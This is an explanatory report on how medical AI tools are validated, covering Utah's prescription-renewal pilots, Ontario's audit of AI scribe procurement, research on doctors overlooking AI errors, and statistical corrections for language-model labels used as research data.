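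The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI's questions cover the things the board had listed, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

The doctors' approval is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't support phase two, which removes that approval. The board's case also has a gap because it compares the tool with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal. If a busy doctor only glances at each request before approving it, the tool's questions might be an improvement. To settle this, somebody would have to measure how many unsuitable renewals doctors approve in ordinary practice, just as the clinic has to measure how many wrong bookings its clerk misses.

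The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) sided with the board in May, arguing that it is unsafe to treat renewal as a low-risk administrative exercise.

### Which records the tool can see

On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether the tool should have to consult a patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office considered three options:

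- **A:** renew only if the tool can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video appointment;
- **B:** recommend one or the other, and record the patient's reason for declining;
- **C:** leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended option B. It noted that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so option A could exclude some of the people the pilot is supposed to help. Going without a drug is also dangerous, and the memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Ordinary practice often falls short of option A too. For instance, Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to a 30-day supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

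The office conceded that these comparisons have limits. Doctors in emergency departments may lack a patient's record, but they can examine the patient. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's tool deals with.

Two of the office's other arguments for option B are weaker. One is that doctors still review every renewal in phase one, but they no longer review every one in phase two. The other is that the approved list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum mentions blood tests as relevant to metformin and statins, which were on the list, and would require current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

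The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for certain drugs. Patients on those blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the request to a doctor. They would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The office wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list, and later removed both it and butalbital, a headache drug. These changes make more sense than a single error limit for all drugs, because they add review where a mistake would do the most harm.

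The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service claiming that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state's slides list clearer liability terms and stronger medical record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

### Agreement targets in Utah's other pilots

Later agreements do set numerical requirements. Legion Health's tool renews antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs for patients on long-term treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. It also requires the tool to hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

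Nolla Health's tool goes beyond renewals and can prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. They can switch to checking prescriptions afterwards only once the tool has reached at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and has not missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires the tool to block the request or pass it on.

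| Pilot | Agreement needed to leave the first phase | Most disagreements allowed in 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | No figure in the signed agreement | No limit |
| Legion Health | More than 98% | 4 |
| Nolla Health | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops | 12 |

Doctronic's 91% agreement would have failed both targets, if the state counted agreement in the same way. Even a pass would be limited evidence, because four disagreements in 250 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. Legion's second target allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

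Agreement is a convenient criterion because doctors are reviewing the cases anyway, and it measures the tool on its actual task. But a company can raise agreement on renewals by passing more of the difficult cases to doctors, which may be safe but saves less work. A target can also be unrealistic. If two doctors would agree on only 91% of cases, a tool is unlikely to reach 98% unless its cases are easier or the reviewers tend to follow its recommendations. The state should therefore measure agreement between doctors before it chooses a target.

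The largest weakness is that a request for a more recent blood test counts as much as a missed pregnancy. Nolla's rule on hard stops addresses this by setting a separate limit for severe errors. But the tool can be tested against that limit only on patients who have a hard-stop condition, such as pregnancy. If 15 of the first 300 patients have one and the tool catches all 15, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 18%.

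Nolla's pilot also has a way back. A severe adverse event triggers an immediate pause and a return to full review by doctors.

Utah approved the Nolla pilot and two others in October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI's pilot will renew prescriptions for stable adults with long-term conditions, and that doctors will again check renewals before they take effect at first, and afterwards in a later phase. The office's FAQ gives no agreement target for August AI. Expect Fitness's pilot will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA* reports that none of the three pilots had started when they were approved, and that each company needs written permission to move to a later phase.

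Utah has also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report their findings. Third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

### After October 2026

Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October 2026. The company could ask for another 12, but in late November the office's FAQ still described any continuation as "a decision this office has to make". The FAQ doesn't mention any medication group that has reached phase two. Unless one has, every Doctronic renewal in Utah so far has needed a doctor's approval.

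## How does partial validation lead to misplaced trust?

Partial validation is testing that covers only some of the parts, cases or conditions that safe use depends on. Most testing is partial, and a partial test can still be useful. It misleads when people treat a good result on the tested part as evidence about the rest. Doctronic did this in Utah when it cited 99.2% agreement in urgent care to support a tool for renewing prescriptions.

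Ontario's approval of AI scribes, which record consultations and draft the medical notes, is a more detailed example. In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy a scribe. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how 20 vendors got onto that list.

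### Two recordings

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of conversations between clinicians and patients. The vendors ran their scribes on the recordings and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from the provincial agency Ontario Health and from OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools, then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

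| Error in the notes | Approved scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed some or all mental health details in both tests | 6 |

All 20 made at least one kind of error. Some notes said that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient was anxious, when nobody in the recording had mentioned either. Others added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan.

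The 60% rate of wrong drug names may not apply to the scribes' notes in general, because all the scribes processed the same two conversations and one drug name that was hard to hear might account for most of the 12 errors. Two recordings would also be far too few to show that a scribe was accurate. By the formula for clean samples, a scribe that made no errors in either note could still make errors in up to 78% of consultations.

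Two conversations also can't cover the situations in which scribes make more errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 38% of the 141 who used an AI scribe said it made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said the same of patients with complicated histories. Even a long test of note-writing would leave out what happens when doctors and patients act on the notes, and how people acted on the output mattered a great deal in Bean and colleagues' chatbot study.

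### Twenty points out of 530

The two recordings revealed serious problems, but those problems had little effect on which vendors were approved. Supply Ontario scored vendors out of 530 points, and only 20 of those were for accuracy.

| Criterion | Maximum score | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
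| Security, including outside assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score on any single criterion. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if its notes had scored zero for accuracy. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed, because the other criteria were worth 407 points.

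A company with no presence in Ontario could earn at most 371 points, exactly the pass mark, so it needed full marks on everything else, including its notes. A local company could pass with no points for its notes.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but rejected the change in weights. It argued that the weights were appropriate once the mandatory criteria were included, since vendors had to confirm at an earlier stage that their scribes produced comprehensive notes. That confirmation was only the vendor's own claim. Still, the minimum scores were the more useful recommendation, because they would exclude a vendor with no points for accuracy at any weight, while a higher weight alone may not. If accuracy had been worth 100 points instead of 20 and the pass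 mark had stayed at 70%, a vendor would have needed 427 of 610 points and could have earned 510 without any for accuracy.

The clinic avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each harm, but the problem would return if the managers combined accuracy, speed and cost into one score.

### Taking the vendor's word

Supply Ontario also relied on vendors to describe their own products. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no assessment of security threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. When a vendor did send an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether the auditors had looked at risks specific to AI. Vendors had to describe their precautions against bias, such as a scribe misunderstanding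 an accent, but did not have to send test results.

The accuracy test also depended on vendors' honesty, because they produced the notes in their own offices. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a scribe produced an error-free pair of notes on one attempt in five, a vendor who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one error-free pair. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, and since all 20 submitted notes with errors, any that tried had little success. Supply Ontario has said it will consider live demonstrations in future.

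In England, the National Health Service told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only AI scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category.

The audit also covered a service that will compare people's faces with their identity documents before they can use government services online. Its vendor had tested face matching on 214 people. Even if the service had matched all 214 correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 1.4%. For a demographic group that made up 5% of the sample, or about 11 people, the upper limit would be about 24%. A later test of whether the service could detect fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

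In this case the vendor itself had reported that the group of 214 was "too small" and not diverse enough, but the ministry didn't challenge the gaps in the testing or plan a more representative test. The ministry has since said that it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse test users, and that people can verify their identity in person instead. The in-person option is a safeguard because someone the software wrongly rejects still has a way to get the service.

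### The government's reply

Auditor General Shelley Spence concluded that Supply Ontario had not adequately evaluated the scribes before they were introduced, the radio station CJME reported. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors occurred while the province was choosing scribes and were "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

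The faulty notes in the audit were not about real patients, as he says, but the test was meant to predict how the scribes would perform with real patients, and Supply Ontario approved the scribes that had made the errors. If errors in a simulation don't count as evidence about real consultations, neither do good notes, and the province had no evidence that the scribes were accurate.

The minister's argument would be stronger if the scribes had improved since the test. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, participants in its discussions similarly pointed out that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that such tools change quickly. They concluded that the tools need regular re-evaluation because their accuracy can improve or decline.

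The other defence of the scribes is that doctors review the notes. OntarioMD's guidelines tell them to, but the scribes didn't have to include a sign-off step, so the province can't tell from the software whether anyone has looked at a note. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore whether future contracts can require one. A sign-off would help somewhat, but like the booking clerk's hurried approvals, it wouldn't show that anyone had read the note.

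### How often do doctors catch AI errors?

*For the record*, a review of research on scribes and similar tools, has the best evidence for the government's side. It cites a study of notes produced with speech-recognition software, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, equivalent to catching about 88% of them.

A more recent experiment had a much worse result. In 2025, Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. All but one doctor "sent" at least one reply containing an error (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal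 messages*).

Doctors who catch 88% of serious errors leave 12 of every 100 in the notes, while those who catch 25% to 35% leave 65 to 75.

Ontario's doctors have an advantage over those in Biro's experiment, because they took part in the conversation that the note describes. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug may well notice if the note names another one. But a language model's errors tend to read smoothly, unlike speech-recognition errors, which often stand out because they put an odd word in the middle of a sentence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent text makes people trust a system too much, but found no study that tested this directly.

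Review also takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 25 patients a day would spend almost two hours a day editing, and would be strongly tempted to skim.

Faulty advice can also change a doctor's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested this in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three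 of the patients.

| | Advice without inserted errors | Advice with errors on three patients | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

With only 44 doctors, the true difference in reasoning scores could plausibly be from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The scores also cover all six patients, so if the whole difference came from the three with faulty advice, the doctors' reasoning scores for those three fell by about 28 points.

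The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. Diagnosing a patient is also a different task from checking a note. But the trial does show that a course on AI didn't protect these doctors from the AI's errors, even when they were free to ignore its advice.

Doctors may be especially vulnerable to errors from a system that has earned their trust. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell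 from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because errors were so frequent, the study doesn't show how radiologists would respond to a system that is rarely wrong.

### Reviewing scribe notes

Few studies have looked at doctors checking notes written by AI scribes. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all the errors it flagged were real, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But some may have been false alarms, and the vendor sells automated review, so it has a reason to make unaided clinicians look unreliable.

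Omissions are a particular worry because 17 of Ontario's 20 scribes left out mental health details. *For the record* suggests that omissions are harder to spot than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught them about as often as factual errors, but that language models acting as judges are particularly bad at catching them. None of the five remedies tested, including more votes and different instructions, made the judges good enough to pick out individual faulty notes. Ontario therefore couldn't easily solve the problem by having a second model check the first.

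In the survey of British GPs, 44% of users said they find errors in 10–30% of what their scribe writes. 41% correct nearly all of its notes, and 16% correct a tenth or fewer. A GP who rarely makes corrections may have a better scribe or may read the notes less carefully, and a survey can't show which.

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg point out in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that relying on review requires reviewers who can find the errors and who actually do the review. They argue that the published evidence on AI scribes establishes neither, because studies have mostly measured time saved and doctors' workload. Ontario's defence therefore depends on the share of errors its doctors catch, which nobody has measured.

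People can review AI advice better when they also see information about its reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the judgements of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone, though the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The rating is less reliable if the three models share ChatGPT's errors, and Kim and colleagues' results on correlated errors suggest they might.

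The province's approval and doctors' review may each make the other less rigorous. Officials can tolerate a weak accuracy test because they expect doctors to check the notes, and doctors can skim the notes because the province has approved the scribe. Nobody has tested whether official approval makes doctors less careful, but in Dratsch's study, radiologists trusted a fictitious product after only ten correct suggestions.

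### When unreviewed labels become research data

A doctor might notice an error in one patient's note, but errors are harder to notice when software labels thousands of documents and a researcher looks only at the totals.

Suppose the clinic's tool labels each referral letter by whether the patient smokes, and a researcher uses the labels to compare patients from rural and city practices. In each group, 20% of patients actually smoke, and the tool correctly labels 90% of them. But city doctors write longer letters, which often mention a partner's smoking, so the tool mislabels 10% of city non-smokers as smokers, compared with 5% of rural ones.

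| Per 1,000 patients | Rural | City |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers labelled as smokers | 180 | 180 |
| Non-smokers labelled as smokers | 40 | 80 |
| Share labelled as smokers | 22% | 26% |
| Share of labels that are correct | 94% | 90% |

The researcher would conclude that smoking is more common in the city, although there is no difference. Testing the tool on an equal mix of letters would give an accuracy of 92%, which sounds good enough and doesn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 letters from each group, the gap between 22% and 26% would be statistically significant by the usual test. With 10,000 from each, the researcher would be more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

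The same errors can also hide a real difference. If only 15% of city patients smoked, the tool would label 22% of patients as smokers in both groups.

Similarly, if one region's doctors use an AI scribe that often leaves out mental health details, a study based on their notes could find less mental illness there than in a region with a better scribe.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model's labels lead to wrong conclusions. The title refers to "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. The team took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. One task, for example, was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The team had 18 models do the tasks with several versions of the instructions, which produced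 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or reversed the direction of the difference. To calculate the overall risk of a wrong conclusion, they gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

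The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5% for recognising humour to more than 65% for some models classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Better models had a lower risk, but a model's accuracy on the task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the nature of the task. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 1%.

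A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and instructions. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

Some of these figures may overstate the problem. Many conclusions changed because results were close to the significance threshold, where the risk approached 70%. A second team of human labellers would sometimes have changed those conclusions too. The models were from the GPT-4o era, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. However, the team left out texts on which human labellers disagreed, so ordinary research data may be harder to label.

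The study also found that, of 93 papers on using language models for such labelling, 85 recommended the practice in at least some conditions, and 48 of those 85 ignored validation.

### Correcting the totals with a checked sample

A researcher can correct for the tool's errors without checking every label. People label a random sample of the documents, and the researcher adds the average difference between their labels and the tool's to the tool's overall result. If a label is 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker, then

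corrected share = tool's share + average of (human label − tool's label) in the sample.

Suppose people check 500 random letters from city practices. On average, they will find 40 non-smokers whom the tool labelled as smokers and 10 smokers whom it missed. The average difference is (10 − 40) ÷ 500, or −6 percentage points, which lowers the city's share of smokers from 26% to 20%. In 500 rural letters, they will find on average 20 non-smokers labelled as smokers and 10 missed smokers. That difference of −2 percentage points lowers the rural share from 22% to 20%, which removes the false gap between city and rural practices.

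The researcher has to correct each group separately. The average difference across all 1,000 checked letters is −4%, and applying it to both groups would give 18% and 22%, which leaves the false gap as wide as before. As with the clinic's other checks, the sample also has to be random and the human labels correct.

The correction makes the result less certain. With 500 checked letters in each group, the corrected gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, even if the tool has labelled so many letters that its totals are practically exact. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 7.7 points, so the researcher could easily miss a real difference of 5 points.

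The tool's labels are still useful in this example. If the researcher used only the 500 human labels in each group, the margin of error would be about 5 points, and matching the precision of the corrected result would take roughly twice as many human labels. But if the tool disagreed with people on more than about 16% of the letters, this simple correction would be no more precise than ignoring the tool.

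Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate corrections based on the same idea. Both reduced false findings to the expected level, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using human labels alone often gave the best protection against false findings. With 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But researchers using only human labels also missed real differences, and even with 1,000 labels the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

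None of these methods corrects the individual records. The study would report the right share of smokers, but the 80 non-smokers per 1,000 city patients would still have the wrong label in their files, where a doctor might act on it.

### Partial tests as early screening

Small tests are still useful because they are quick and cheap, and they can rule out poor tools before anyone spends months on a full validation. The table shows how likely a tool is to produce no faulty notes in a test, assuming its errors are independent.

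| Share of the tool's notes with an error | 2 recordings | 5 recordings | 20 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 1% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

A test on five recordings would expose almost every tool that makes an error in half its notes, but it would hardly distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 1%. A buyer with 20 candidate tools could use the test to eliminate the worst and then study the remaining few properly.

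Small tests can also reveal a weakness common to a whole class of tools. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes with human note-takers on five standardised visits. The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Five visits are too few to estimate any scribe's error rate, but enough to show that a buyer shouldn't assume the notes are as good as a clinician's.

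By this standard, Ontario's two recordings worked, because they exposed errors in all 20 scribes. Supply Ontario could have sent the results to the vendors, asked for improvements and tested the scribes again with new recordings.

Supporters of the approvals could answer that rejecting every vendor would have left doctors to choose scribes without guidance. Doctors were already doing so, sometimes with bad results. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool used by a former staff member of an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. Scribes also save time. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes of record-keeping per eight hours of scheduled time, and trainee doctors saved 94 minutes.

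That is a reasonable case for a provisional list, but the list should tell doctors what the test found. A doctor who knew that a scribe had recorded the wrong drug in the test would have good reason to check every prescription in its notes. The province could meanwhile have collected better evidence from real consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the notes for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that didn't belong, and scored each error by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.
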